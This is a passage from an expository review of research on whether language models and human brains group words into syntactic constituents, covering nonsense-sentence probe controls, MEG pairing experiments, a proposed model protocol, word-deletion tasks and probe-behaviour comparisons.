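GPT-2's result has another problem. When a tokenizer split a word, Maudslay and Cotterell used the state of its first token. If "provicated" is split into "prov" and "icated", BERT's state at "prov" can reflect the ending, but GPT-2's cannot, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. The GPT-2 probe may therefore have had to place a word without the ending that marks it as a verb.

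The drop might come from the probes, which had learned from ordinary sentences and could have picked up cues from meaning there. For this reason, Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax. They recommended also training probes on sentences with invented words, but they didn't have enough such words to do it.

### Nonsense made of real words

Arps and colleagues built nonsense sentences from existing words in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. They replaced a content word only with one that occurred elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. They also corrected the word forms and the choice between "a" and "an". For example, "Your cat will adjust quickly" became "Your health will starve inappropriateliest", where the malformed last word is an occasional mistake of the method.

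The probes learned from ordinary sentences. The table shows how often they found a word's head in English. mGPT is a multilingual text generator.

| Source of the vectors | Ordinary sentences | Nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| RoBERTa | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| mGPT | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-2 | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| mBERT, starting vectors only | 45.6% | 42.1% |

In the last row, the accuracy of the probe on the starting vectors, which contain no information about context, fell by 3.5 points, almost as much as mBERT's. mBERT's lead over its own starting vectors therefore hardly changed, from 28.6 points to 28.3. The accuracy gained from context here doesn't seem to depend much on whether the words make sense together.

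The drop was larger in some other languages. For heads and link types together, it ranged from 3.1 to 8.3 points with mBERT and from 6.0 to 13.5 with mGPT, and Arabic had the largest drop with both. Arps and colleagues attribute mGPT's larger drops to its left-to-right processing. In nonsense sentences, a word's neighbours are a more important clue to its role, and mGPT can use only the ones that come before it.

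They conclude that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning. But the test was fairly mild. In English, the procedure replaced only 59% of verbs and 38% of all tokens, with function words and punctuation counted in the total. The replacement words also appeared in their usual grammatical roles. A noun that often serves as a subject could replace another subject, so a probe that had learned which words tend to be subjects could still rely on that.

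Some of the drop may also occur because some nonsense sentences are ungrammatical. In a check of 39 English sentences, two annotators rated an average of 78% of the nonsense versions as grammatical. When Arps and colleagues chose replacements by part of speech and language-specific rules alone, accuracy on English heads fell to 66.0%.

### Whether nonsense disturbs the model

The main objection to nonce sentences is that they may disrupt the model's own processing. A model might group "the old map" but fail to group "the fandy trest" because "fandy" never appeared in its training data. A drop in the probe's accuracy would then reflect the model's trouble with unfamiliar words, and wouldn't show that the probe had relied on familiar words in ordinary sentences.

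The much larger drop in the study by Maudslay and Cotterell fits this objection, since a model has probably never encountered the invented words. Arps and colleagues offered a similar explanation in their earlier chunking study. The studies aren't directly comparable, because they used different probes and replaced different numbers of words. Another hint comes from the chunking study, where even probes trained only on the most heavily altered text labelled more words correctly in ordinary sentences (93.6%) than in altered ones (90.2%).

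Tokenization is one likely cause when the words are invented, because the tokenizer usually splits them into several pieces. Li and Subramani tested analogies by adding and subtracting starting vectors. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen". Whole-word vectors worked much better than averages of the vectors for a word's pieces. So splitting even a real word loses information, although later layers may restore some of it.

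A researcher can measure this effect by cutting ordinary words into unusual pieces, as Busigin and Pinter did with "error", and leaving the sentences otherwise unchanged. If accuracy falls as far as it does with invented words, tokenization is enough to explain the drop.

Another solution is to use nonce words that have no spelling. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes nonce words that exist only as vectors. Each vector is as close to the centre of a group of real tokens as those tokens are, but its cosine similarity to even the most similar real token is only about 0.2. In a test of "a" and "an", vectors on the consonant side almost always led the models to choose "a", and most of those on the vowel side led them to choose "an", so the models could evidently use these vectors as words. For a test of phrases, a researcher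 could sample vectors near the nouns and insert each as a single token, although the vector would still reveal that the word is a noun.

Unpredictable words may be less of a problem than unfamiliar ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that surprisal had little effect on their probes, and they suggest that probes should therefore work better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested links. But they measured surprising words in otherwise meaningful sentences, and a sentence full of invented words is a much greater disturbance.

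### Related tests on newer models

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) tested six models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. The study used nonce words but did not train a probe. The models saw ten labelled examples and then judged whether a new sentence followed the same rule. Some rules came from the grammar of English, Italian or Japanese, and others depended on counting, such as placing "doesn't" fifth in the sentence.

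The components that mattered most for the natural rules also influenced judgments of nonce sentences, which suggests that these components don't depend on familiar words. This is weaker evidence for nesting, because a model can detect the errors in the natural rules' ungrammatical sentences from a single pair of neighbouring words. Those sentences had their last two words swapped, as in "a woman reads chapter a".

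Chen and Chin checked whether the main verb, such as "think" or "expect", had caused the distances to differ between their questions. They repeated the comparison with the same main verb before both kinds of clause. In every model, the subject was still closer to its verb in clauses like "he ate" than in clauses like "him to eat". The main verb therefore does not explain the difference, but the two kinds of clause still differ in their pronoun and verb form.

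### Cues that survive in nonsense

Most nonce sentences keep their function words and endings. In "The blims dorped a fandy trest", "the" and "a" open phrases, "-s" suggests a noun, "-ed" a verb and "-y" an adjective. A probe could learn one label for each of these cues and treat any other word as a noun. It would output B, E, B, B, I, E, again the correct labels, without any information about groups. The high accuracy for inflection at every depth shows that a probe can easily read such endings from hidden states.

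A nonce test can remove meaning and memorised words, but it has to keep the cues that make a sentence recognisable as English. Without those cues, as in "blim dorp fand trest", nobody could tell how to group the words, so a model's failure to group them wouldn't be evidence about whether it forms chunks.

### Reading the controls together

The invented results below are for a probe that predicts chunk labels. The tag probe receives the tags of a word and its two neighbours. Its score stays the same because replacing or splitting words doesn't change their tags. For simplicity, the test sentences have the same structures in every row.

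| Test sentences (invented results) | Hidden states | Static vectors | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 76% | 83% |
| Ordinary, no content words shared with training | 91% | 72% | 83% |
| Nonsense made of real words | 88% | 69% | 83% |
| Invented words | 79% | 58% | 83% |
| Ordinary words cut into unusual pieces | 82% | 62% | 83% |

The results for hidden states suggest that the probe does not rely heavily on familiar words. Removing shared content words lowers its score by only 3 points, so it memorised little. Its score falls by 15 points with invented words (first and fourth rows), but tokenization could account for most of that drop, since cutting ordinary words into pieces lowers the score by 12 points.

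The hidden states' lead over static vectors stays between 18 and 21 points, which shows that context helps in every condition. Their lead over the tag probe is smaller, at 11 points on ordinary sentences and 5 on nonsense made of real words. Those 5 points are the best evidence in the table for something beyond word classes and familiar meanings, but a tag probe with a slightly wider window might remove them.

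With invented words, the probe on hidden states scores 4 points lower than the probe on part-of-speech tags. The tag probe receives the label "noun" for "trest", while the model has to infer it, so the gap doesn't show that the model has stopped grouping words.

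## Changing the grouping while the words stay the same

Another test keeps the words the same and changes only how they are grouped, so the words alone can't explain a change in the hidden states. This is the reverse of testing with nonsense sentences, which changes the words but keeps the cues to grouping.

### Two rules for pairing nouns

Jin and colleagues took this approach with 16 people, using MEG to record their brain activity as they listened to lists of 24 Mandarin nouns at two nouns a second. Each noun named either a living thing (L), such as "panda", or a nonliving thing (N), such as "teacup". The lists had no grammar and no pauses to mark groups.

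The listeners had to divide each list into pairs. The two words in a pair had to come from the same category in one part of the experiment and from different categories in the other. About a quarter of the lists contained invalid pairs, and after each list the listeners reported whether they had heard any. They answered correctly 85% of the time under the same-category rule and 86% under the different-category rule.

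In half of the lists, the two valid kinds of pair alternated.

| Rule | Alternating list |
|---|---|
| Same category | LL NN LL NN |
| Different categories | LN NL LN NL |

Both lists repeat a cycle of two living and two nonliving things. The second list just starts one word later in the cycle.

### What each explanation predicts

The cycle of four words lasts two seconds, so a response to the cycle appears at 0.5 Hz. Each pair lasts one second, so a response to pairs appears at 1 Hz. The table gives the strength of each response, calculated as in the earlier frequency-tagging examples. In the last column, a positive sign means the wave peaks on the odd words, and a negative sign means it peaks on the even ones. For simplicity, a word counts as related to the previous word only if both belong to the same category.

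| The response marks | Rule | Four words | 0.5 Hz | 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | Same | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Living things | Different | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Words unrelated to the previous one | Same | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Words unrelated to the previous one | Different | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | −2 |
| The start of a pair | Same | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | +2 |
| The start of a pair | Different | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | +2 |

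A response to word properties peaks at 0.5 Hz but not at 1 Hz. Relatedness and grouping both produce a peak at 1 Hz, but they differ in phase, the point a wave has reached in its cycle at a given moment. A 1 Hz cycle lasts two words, so moving the words by one place shifts the relatedness wave by half a cycle, or 180°. The pairs start at the same times under both rules, so grouping predicts a phase difference of 0°.

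This design tests more than relatedness. Any response that depends only on the current word and the few words before it has to move when the words move, so if it has a 1 Hz wave, that wave will reverse between the rules.

In the other half of the lists, the researchers put the valid pairs in random order. Relatedness still predicts that the peak moves from the first word of a pair to the second when the rule changes from same-category to different-category. Under the same-category rule, the second word is always related to the word before it, but the first word is related to the word before it only half the time. The predicted average response is 0.5 at the first word and 0 at the second. Under the different-category rule, the predicted averages are 0.5 and 1.

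The random lists were also meant to stop listeners from ignoring the first word under the different-category rule and pairing the rest by the same-category rule. This would have been possible if all the lists had alternated.

### What the recordings showed

Both kinds of list produced a clear peak at 1 Hz and no significant peak at 0.5 Hz. The table gives the phase difference between the two rules at 1 Hz.

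| | Alternating lists | Random lists |
|---|---|---|
| Mean phase difference | 0.5° | 20.3° |
| 99% interval | −22.9° to 18.7° | −0.1° to 56.6° |
| Sensors significantly closer to 0° than to 180° | 258 of 306 | 196 of 306 |

The results fit grouping far better than relatedness. In the random lists, the interval barely includes zero, so there may be a small real shift (20.3°, or about 56 milliseconds). When reviewers asked about it, Jin and colleagues replied that the effect was neither strong nor reliable.

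Relatedness can contribute to the response even when the phase difference is 0°. Suppose grouping contributes +3 under both rules, while relatedness contributes +1 under one and −1 under the other. The totals are +4 and +2, which have the same phase but different strengths. Jin and colleagues found no significant difference in strength between the rules, which suggests that any contribution from relatedness was small.

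The listeners must have recognised the categories to do the task, so their brains had this information even though MEG showed no peak at 0.5 Hz. A language model would probably show a large peak there, because its starting vectors already reflect word meaning. That peak wouldn't interfere with the measurement at 1 Hz, since a steady response to one category adds nothing at that frequency.

Reviewers raised a more serious objection. The listeners had to make a silent decision about every pair, and a decision signal would have the same rhythm and phase as a response to the pair itself. Jin and colleagues answered that the best-known decision signal is strongest over the centre of the head, while their response appeared on both sides. They accept that the response may still reflect some kind of decision-making.

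Prediction could also have contributed. Once listeners know the rule and the first word of a pair, they know the category of the second, but in the random lists they can't predict the category of the first. A response to unpredictable words would therefore peak at the start of each pair under both rules. Jin and colleagues point out that such predictions depend on the pairing rule. This reply is reasonable for people, but language models learn by predicting the next word, so a test on models has to treat prediction as a separate explanation.

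### The same list with a different task

In a follow-up, *Delta-band neural tracking primarily reflects rule-based chunking instead of semantic relatedness*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2022) kept the lists but changed the task. Sixteen people heard nouns in the order NN LL NN LL and listened for different things in separate blocks.

| The listeners had to notice | Response at 1 Hz |
|---|---|
| Changes of voice | No significant peak |
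| Abstract nouns, such as "honor" | Significant peak |
| Pairs with words from different categories | Significantly stronger peak |

The words were equally related in all three blocks, so relatedness can't explain why the response grew when people had to form pairs. It may explain the peak in the abstract-noun task, but some listeners may have paired the words anyway, since the researchers had described all the tasks in advance. The pairing task may also have taken more effort, as people were right 80% of the time, compared with 91% in the abstract-noun task.

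Lu and colleagues also played two-word sentences, each a noun and a verb, during the abstract-noun task. Static word vectors predicted similar peaks for the sentences and the noun pairs, but the brain's response to the sentences was stronger. This comparison is less convincing because the sentences and the noun pairs use different words. A simulation based only on word frequency predicted a 1 Hz peak for the sentences and none for the noun pairs.

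### A version for language models

The procedure that An and colleagues used to find rhythmic neurons provides much of what is needed to run this experiment on a language model, but its control shuffles the words instead of regrouping them. Nobody seems to have published a version in which a prompt states the pairing rule, so the steps below are a proposal.

1. Choose nouns that the tokenizer keeps whole, and match the living and nonliving ones for frequency. Separate them with spaces only, because commas would add tokens.
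2. State the rule before the list, so that the states at the nouns can reflect it. Word each rule in several ways, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.
3. After the list, ask whether every pair is valid. If the model can't do this well above chance, its activations say little about whether it can group words.
4. Record every neuron's activation at each noun in the valid lists. Leave out the first four nouns, as Jin and colleagues did by dropping the first two seconds.
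5. For each neuron, subtract its average at the even positions from its average at the odd ones. Call the result D_same under the same-category rule and D_diff under the different-category rule.
6. Calculate the part of the rhythm that stays the same, (D_same + D_diff)/2, and the part that reverses, (D_same − D_diff)/2.
7. Repeat the test with an instruction that doesn't mention pairs, such as asking the model to look for abstract nouns.

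With one value per word, a wave that repeats every two words can only peak on the odd words or the even ones. The phase difference is therefore always 0° or 180°, and the sign of D determines which. For example, a neuron with D_same = 0.8 and D_diff = 0.4 has a constant part of 0.6 and a reversing part of 0.2. A neuron with D_same = 0.5 and D_diff = −0.7 has a constant part of −0.1 and a reversing part of 0.6, which fits relatedness better than grouping.

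A large model has so many neurons that some will have a large constant part by chance. The researcher should use half of the lists to pick the neurons and the other half to measure them.

Comparing alternating and random lists helps show whether a rhythm reflects prediction. After a few words of an alternating list, the model can predict the category of every word, so surprise at the category should be low at both words of each pair. In a random list, it should be higher at the first word of each pair. A rhythm that appears only in the random lists therefore probably reflects prediction.

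### Odd and even positions

Word position is a confound in this protocol. The pairs always start on odd-numbered words, so a neuron that responds to every odd position would have a constant rhythm under both rules without grouping anything. The instruction that doesn't mention pairs would expose a neuron that always responds this way, but not one that does so only when the prompt mentions pairs.

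The human experiment has the same weakness. Every pair lasted exactly one second, so listeners could have relied on timing. Henke and colleagues note that listeners are more likely to place a boundary the longer a chunk lasts.

A researcher can run a better control with a language model, by giving it exactly the same list under both rules and changing where the pairs start. One example is the nine-word list LLNNLLNNL.

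| Instruction | Grouping |
|---|---|
| Pair words from the same category, and leave the last word alone | LL NN LL NN L |
| Leave the first word alone, and pair words from different categories | L LN NL LN NL |

The words and their positions now stay the same and only the grouping changes, so each explanation leads to a different pair of predictions for the 1 Hz rhythm.

| The rhythm follows | Shifted list, same start | Same list, shifted start |
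|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Reverses | Stays |
| Odd and even positions | Stays | Stays |
| Pairs | Stays | Reverses |

The same method can test nesting if the prompt also asks the model to combine pairs into groups of four. In the list LLNNLLNN, the larger groups can start at the first word, as [[LL] [NN]], or at the third, as [[NN] [LL]]. The pairs are the same in both cases, so a response to pairs doesn't change, but a response to the larger groups shifts by two words, which is half a cycle of its 0.5 Hz rhythm. The word categories also produce a 0.5 Hz rhythm, but it doesn't shift because the list is the same.

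### Groups of unequal length

Shifting where the groups start doesn't fully rule out counting, because a model could count in twos from wherever the prompt tells it to begin. To prevent this, the groups should vary in length, and their boundaries should depend on both the words and the grouping rule.

| Rule | Groups |
|---|---|
| Each group starts with a living thing | [fox cup lamp] [owl key] [hen spoon brick pen] [cat] |
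| Each group ends with a living thing | [fox] [cup lamp owl] [key hen] [spoon brick pen cat] |

Counting words doesn't show where a group starts, because the groups contain between one and four words. A neuron that marks the start of a group should respond more to "owl" than to "key" under the first rule, and more to "key" under the second. The researcher should compare the first words of groups rather than the last words, because under the first rule a left-to-right model can't know that "lamp" ends a group until it reaches "owl".

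These lists have no fixed rhythm, so frequency tagging no longer works. That matters less for models than for brains. Brain recordings are noisy, and a regular rhythm makes a weak response easier to find, but researchers can compare a model's activations directly, word by word.

A neuron could still pass by following the rule one word at a time, responding to living things under one rule and to the words after them under the other. A stricter test would train a linear probe to tell, from the states of two neighbouring words, whether they belong to the same group. "Lamp" and "owl" belong together only under the second rule, and "owl" and "key" only under the first. No weighted sum of the rule and the two words' categories gives the right answer in all four cases, so a linear probe that succeeds on new lists must be using something the model has already worked out from the rule and the words.

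Even a clear success would show only that the model can group words when a prompt tells it to. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that people probably need deliberate control to follow an explicit pairing rule, which they don't need for ordinary listening. Tests on ordinary sentences have to change the grouping through grammar or context instead.

### The same verb with a different clause

The questions in which Chen and Chin kept the main verb the same come closer to ordinary language. The verb was always "expect", and only the type of clause after it changed:

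- What did she expect he ate?
- What did she expect him to eat?

In most layers of all 13 models, the structural probe placed the pronoun and the last verb farther apart in the second question. The typical difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.39 across models, while the distances in the study's main comparison were around 2 to 3.

The comparison controls for both the main verb and distance in the dependency tree. An automatic parser placed the two words one link apart in nearly all the questions. But the pronoun and verb forms still differ, and the extra "to" in the second question separates the two words, which are adjacent in the first. The first question is also rather unusual English.

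The control also weakens one of the study's main results, that the probe places "he" and "ate" closer together after verbs like "think" than it places "him" and "eat" after verbs like "see". When "expect" replaced "think", the typical distance between "he" and "ate" was slightly larger than between "him" and "eat" in four of the models. Chen and Chin suggest that "expect" is a less typical verb for this kind of clause.

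There is also some doubt about the tree. Chen and Chin acknowledge another analysis, in which "him" in "expect him to eat" depends on "expect". This puts "him" two links from "eat", so a larger distance would be correct. The larger distance would still be evidence that the model groups the words differently in the two questions, but explaining it wouldn't require the theory of phases they favour.

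Their own word lists allow a cleaner comparison:

- What did she see the student read?
- What did she think the student read?

"The student" has the same form in both roles, and the past tense of "read" is spelled like its base form, so only the main verb differs. In 11 of the 13 models, the distance was shorter after verbs like "think" for each of the 20 verbs that could end the question, including "read", so a change in spelling can't be the whole explanation. Restricting the analysis to nouns like "student" would also remove the difference between "he" and "him".

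Chen and Chin replaced the model's internal state for the main verb while keeping every word of the question the same. Swapping in the state from a verb of the other type typically changed the distances by 0.2 to 0.6. A state from a verb of the same type changed them by at most 0.17, so the effect isn't just a reaction to any disturbance.

Eight of the 13 models showed the full predicted pattern. About 3 would show it by chance if the two distances moved up or down at random and the two directions of exchange mirrored each other. In three of the other five models, the pronoun and the last verb moved apart when they should have moved closer together. For one of these, Qwen3 4B, Chen and Chin suspect that the distance depends more on the surface form or length of the clause than on its structure. The exchange also creates combinations that no grammatical English sentence would produce, such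 as the state for "think" before the words "him to eat".

### Strings with two readings

Ambiguous sentences are the most natural way to change the grouping while keeping every word the same. For example, "sent her kids story books" can be grouped as [her kids] [story books] or [her] [kids story books]. A person may read it one way today and the other way tomorrow, but a model given the same text always computes the same hidden states, apart from tiny numerical differences. A researcher therefore has nothing to compare unless preceding text favours one reading.

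Older studies tested ambiguity through the model's output. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, studied GPT-2 and an older recurrent model on sentences that start ambiguously. For example, "The coach knew the players" can continue with "well", which makes "the players" the object of "knew", or with "had left", which makes it the subject of a new clause. They had the models write many continuations and used the share that fitted each analysis as the estimate of its probability.

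Both analyses often appeared among the continuations, in proportions that varied with the construction and the context. When a later word resolved the ambiguity, the models often continued correctly but sometimes made mistakes. This shows that a model can leave two analyses open, but not that its hidden states contain two groupings, because knowing which words tend to follow "knew the players" might be enough to produce both kinds of continuation.

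*Linguistic ambiguity analysis in ChatGPT* (2023) asked ChatGPT whether sentences were ambiguous. The system missed some standard examples, even when the question pointed to the ambiguous part. For another sentence, it found two of the five readings that a textbook lists. These results describe a system from early 2023. They are also weak evidence about grouping, because a system could group the words in one way and fail to notice the other, as people often do.

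A test of hidden states could put the string after two contexts:

- Ann's children are learning to read. On Friday, Ann sent her kids story books.
- Ann's sister teaches six-year-olds and has run out of books. On Friday, Ann sent her kids story books.

The first context favours the reading in which the books are given to Ann's kids, and the second favours the one in which books for kids are given to her sister. For two pairs of words, the table shows how many links separate the words in each reading.

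| Pair | [her kids] [story books] | [her] [kids story books] |
|---|---|---|
| her, kids | 1 | 3 |
| kids, books | 2 | 1 |

In a left-to-right model, the distance between "her" and "kids" can reflect only the model's predictions at that point, because "story books" comes later. The distance between "kids" and "books" is a better measure, since the model has processed the whole string by the time it reaches "books".

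The two contexts contain different words, and those words alone could change the distance. The researcher therefore also needs to test a string with only one grouping, such as "sent her kids some story books", after the same two contexts. Here are invented distances between "kids" and "books".

| String | After the first context | After the second context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| sent her kids story books | 2.1 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
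| sent her kids some story books | 2.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 |

The contexts reduce the distance by 0.2 even when the grouping can't change, so a change of grouping could explain only the other 0.5. The researcher would need many strings and many contexts for each reading, because in a single example the second context might favour "kids story books" just by mentioning six-year-olds and books close together.

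## Testing whether the model uses the structure

A probe shows what information a researcher can read from a model's hidden states, but the model may not use that information. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the subject is plural, and the second is 1 if a phrase has just ended. To choose the next verb, the later layers multiply the state by the weights (1, 0) and add the results, which leaves only the first number. A probe can detect the end of a phrase from the second number with perfect accuracy, but changing that number would not affect the verb.

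Hidden states probably often contain information that the model doesn't use, since they preserve so much of the preceding text. A model can also use structure in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Two other kinds of test address this problem. In a behavioural test, the researcher gives the model a task in which grouping should affect the answer. In an intervention, the researcher changes the hidden states and checks whether the answer changes. A behavioural test works regardless of how the model encodes the structure, but several mechanisms can produce the same answer. An intervention can test one mechanism if it changes little else.

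### Guessing which words to delete

In *Active Use of Latent Tree-structured Sentence Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2025) gave 372 people and several language models one example of a shortened sentence. The people were native speakers of Chinese or English, or spoke both. The researchers said that John had developed a special way of speaking, gave a sentence with John's version of it, and asked how he would say another sentence. They didn't mention deleting words.

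For example, John might turn "The old man feeds the stray cat" into "The old man feeds". Many rules fit this example, and they give different results for "The young boy looks at the toy store window".

| Rule | John's version |
|---|---|
| Delete the noun phrase at the end | The young boy looks at |
| Delete the phrase after the verb | The young boy looks |
| Delete the last three words | The young boy looks at the |
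| Delete the fifth to seventh words | The young boy looks store window |

Only the first two rules delete a constituent. The constituent rate is the share of responses that delete a constituent. The sentence "The children found an old map" has 14 strings of two or more neighbouring words, not counting the whole sentence, and 4 of them are constituents. Deleting one of these strings at random would give a constituent rate of 29%.

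Both people and models mostly deleted constituents. People's constituent rate was above 90% on sentences as simple as the one about the toy store, but often below 75% on more complicated sentences from treebanks. People and ChatGPT both tended to delete the whole phrase after the verb in English ("at the toy store window"), but only the noun phrase inside it in Chinese. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3, all now old models, gave results broadly similar to ChatGPT's.

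The high rate on simple sentences is weak evidence of grouping, because deleting everything after the verb always removes a constituent in them. The treebank sentences are a better test. The rate is lower on them, but not because people often cut across phrases. In one set, people deleted a string of several words that wasn't a constituent in only 7.3% of trials. In another 17.2% of trials in that set, they added words, reordered them or left the sentence alone, without deleting anything.

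### A comparison model without language training

Liu and colleagues also tested whether word properties and positions were enough for the task. They gave word vectors and positions to an untrained network with GPT-2's design, then trained it on pairs of examples and correct answers. After one pair, its constituent rate was no higher than chance. It needed between about 100 and 3,000 pairs to match ChatGPT and people, depending on the sentences and on whose rate it had to reach. It also tended to delete the noun phrase in both languages, so it didn't reproduce the difference between English and Chinese.

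This comparison shows that one example is not enough to learn the task from scratch. But ChatGPT had already been trained on text, which could have taught it which kinds of word follow each other as well as how words group. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on just as much text but that could use only a few neighbouring words. The network's later success is also hard to interpret, because a transformer can combine its inputs and might have learned to group words during those few thousand examples.

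A separate analysis tested which measures, such as length, position and links between words, best distinguished the deleted strings from random ones. According to the supplement to *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation*, the best measure was usually whether the string was a constituent, though two measures based on dependency trees did about as well for ChatGPT in Chinese. Syntactic structure therefore explains the deletions better than the simple linear measures in the comparison, but the results don't show whether the model uses constituents or dependencies.

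### Rebuilding a tree from deletions

Each response deletes only one string, so Liu and colleagues combined many responses to the same sentence. They scored every string by how often it was deleted and searched for the tree whose constituents had the highest total score. Here are invented figures for 100 deletions from "The children found an old map".

| Deleted string | Deletions | In tree A | In tree B |
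|---|---|---|---|
| an old map | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| found an old map | 20 | Yes | No |
| the children | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| old map | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| children found | 6 | No | No |
| found an | 4 | No | No |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 70 |

Tree A is [[the children] [found [an [old map]]]], and tree B is [[[the children] found] [an [old map]]]. The method selects tree A, which explains 90% of the deletions.

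The method produces a tree even from random deletions, so the evidence is how well the tree fits. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the trees with random ones and with ones drawn by linguists. Trees rebuilt from 34 people who spoke English as a second language explained nearly 80% of their deletions, significantly more than chance. Results for native speakers and ChatGPT were similar. The researchers tried four ways of combining the scores, and three gave consistent results. The human trees cover only 12 sentences, compared with 60 for ChatGPT.

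A reader of Language Log objected that recognising one constituent is not the same as representing a whole nested tree. Pooling the responses strengthens this objection. If half the responses came from a system with only the flat chunk "an old map" and half from one with only "found an old map", the rebuilt tree would nest one phrase inside the other, although neither system had any nesting. Repeated runs of one model could differ in the same way. To test for nesting more directly, a researcher could ask for two successive deletions from the same sentence, the second inside the first.

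The linguist Mark Liberman raised a different objection in Language Log's *Latent trees*, which was that counts of neighbouring words can be enough to recover groupings. In about a billion words of medical text, "sickle cell" occurred 10,561 times and "cell anemia" 2,422 times, which correctly suggests [[sickle cell] anemia]. "Rat bile" occurred 203 times and "bile duct" 22,366 times, which suggests [rat [bile duct]]. A system could therefore use a lexical shortcut to delete constituents, by keeping frequent pairs together.

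### What the reviewers questioned

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, two of the three anonymous reviewers worried that ChatGPT's training data might include syntactic annotations or the treebank sentences themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it did. One of the two noted that ChatGPT could write out treebank-style brackets without being given an example.

Liu and colleagues replied with three analyses. They first tested ChatGPT on new, meaningless sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval". It still deleted constituents much more often than chance, so memorised sentences and frequent word pairs are unlikely to fully explain the result. But it also refused to answer much more often, and the sentences kept their function words, so a rule such as "delete everything from the last 'the' onwards" would still work.

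They then showed that the choice between deleting "at the window" and "the window" varied from verb to verb, although the annotated structure was always the same. People and ChatGPT both tended to keep the preposition when it formed a strong pair with the verb, as in "look at". In English, the strength of the pair correlated with this preference at 0.44 for people and 0.56 for ChatGPT. Annotations alone can't explain the variation, but the result also supports Liberman's point, because associations between words clearly influenced the deletions.

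Finally, they asked ChatGPT to draw the trees explicitly. These trees explained people's deletions less well than the trees rebuilt from ChatGPT's own deletions did. The model therefore did not simply apply the trees it could write out when deleting words, though training on annotations could still have helped it to group words. One reviewer was still not convinced that the new analyses ruled this out.

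The same reviewer doubted that the task measured ordinary language use, because people could solve it with grammar learned at school. The reviewer also noted that ChatGPT's answers depended more on the wording of the prompt than people's did. When the prompt described a man who had had a stroke, ChatGPT sometimes added "uh" and "um".

The supplement includes a harder test, in which meaning determined the grouping. One pair of sentences was "The guy caught the rat with a scar" and "The guy caught the rat with a trap".

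"The rat with a scar" is a plausible constituent, but "the rat with a trap" isn't, because the trap goes with "caught". A system that used the intended grouping should delete "the rat with a scar" more often than "the rat with a trap". ChatGPT deleted it slightly less often, and native English speakers showed no significant difference. Only the second-language speakers showed the expected effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that people don't bother to resolve the ambiguity in this task. That seems plausible, but it also means the task can miss a grouping that people certainly understand when they read for meaning.

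### Probe scores and grammatical choices

If a model's grammatical behaviour depends on the trees that probes find, models with better probe scores should also make better grammatical choices. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model, including the structural probe, and measured how many links in the tree each probe recovered.

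For behaviour, they used BLiMP, a collection of 67 test sets with 1,000 pairs of English sentences in each. The sentences in a pair differ slightly, as in "The mouse by the cats moves" and "The mouse by the cats move", and only one is acceptable. A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The researchers then fitted a line to the 32 models:

accuracy on BLiMP = β₀ + β₁ · (probe score).

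For the structural probe, β₁ was 0.133, so models that scored 10 points higher on the probe were only 1.3 points more accurate on average. Probe scores explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). For a probe that predicted which word each word depends on, β₁ was zero.

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP. The only significant result was for the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. Even this may not be due to syntax, because a control probe that had nothing to do with trees also significantly predicted performance on one phenomenon, irregular word forms. The researchers had trained that probe to recover distances between static word vectors, comparing only words of the same class.

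An average over all links might hide a relation between the model's choice and the few links that matter for it. The researchers therefore looked at the most relevant link, such as the one between a subject and its verb, in four difficult test sets. In three of them, for most models, the probe found this link and the model chose the right sentence, or both failed, in only 40 to 60% of cases. Even unrelated results would often match this way. If a probe finds the link 70% of the time and the model is right 70% of the time, they would match by chance in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases.

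### Why the scores might not match

The simplest of several possible explanations is that the models don't use what the probes find. Alternatively, the probe may be wrong, since structural probes often attach a verb to the wrong noun when another noun comes between the verb and its subject. In "The mouse by the cats moves", the model might link "moves" to "mouse" while the probe links it to "cats".

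The behaviour may not require a tree either. In many BLiMP pairs, a model can probably detect the error from a few neighbouring words, so even a model that encodes trees doesn't need to use them. Probe scores are most likely to be related to behaviour on pairs that a model can't solve with such shortcuts.

The comparison between models is also imprecise. Judging from the reported p-value, the 95% interval for β₁ runs from about −0.04 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with a gain of up to 3 points in accuracy for every 10 points in the probe score. The models aren't independent, since they include four sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5. A better design would follow one model through training and check whether its grammatical choices improve when its probe score does.

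Agarwal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests remain the best measure of a model's syntactic knowledge. Their results show that a probe score can't replace such a test. But the researchers made no interventions, so the results don't show that the models ignore syntax.

### When a probe is right and the model is wrong

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared probes and behaviour on the same sentences, using pairs like these:

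- John told Mary to leave.
- John promised Mary to leave.

In the first sentence, Mary should leave, and in the second, John should. A model that always picks the nearest noun gets the first right and the second wrong. The study tested seven models on 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type. It measured the models' answers, the answers from applying each model's own output step to earlier layers, and the accuracy of linear probes.

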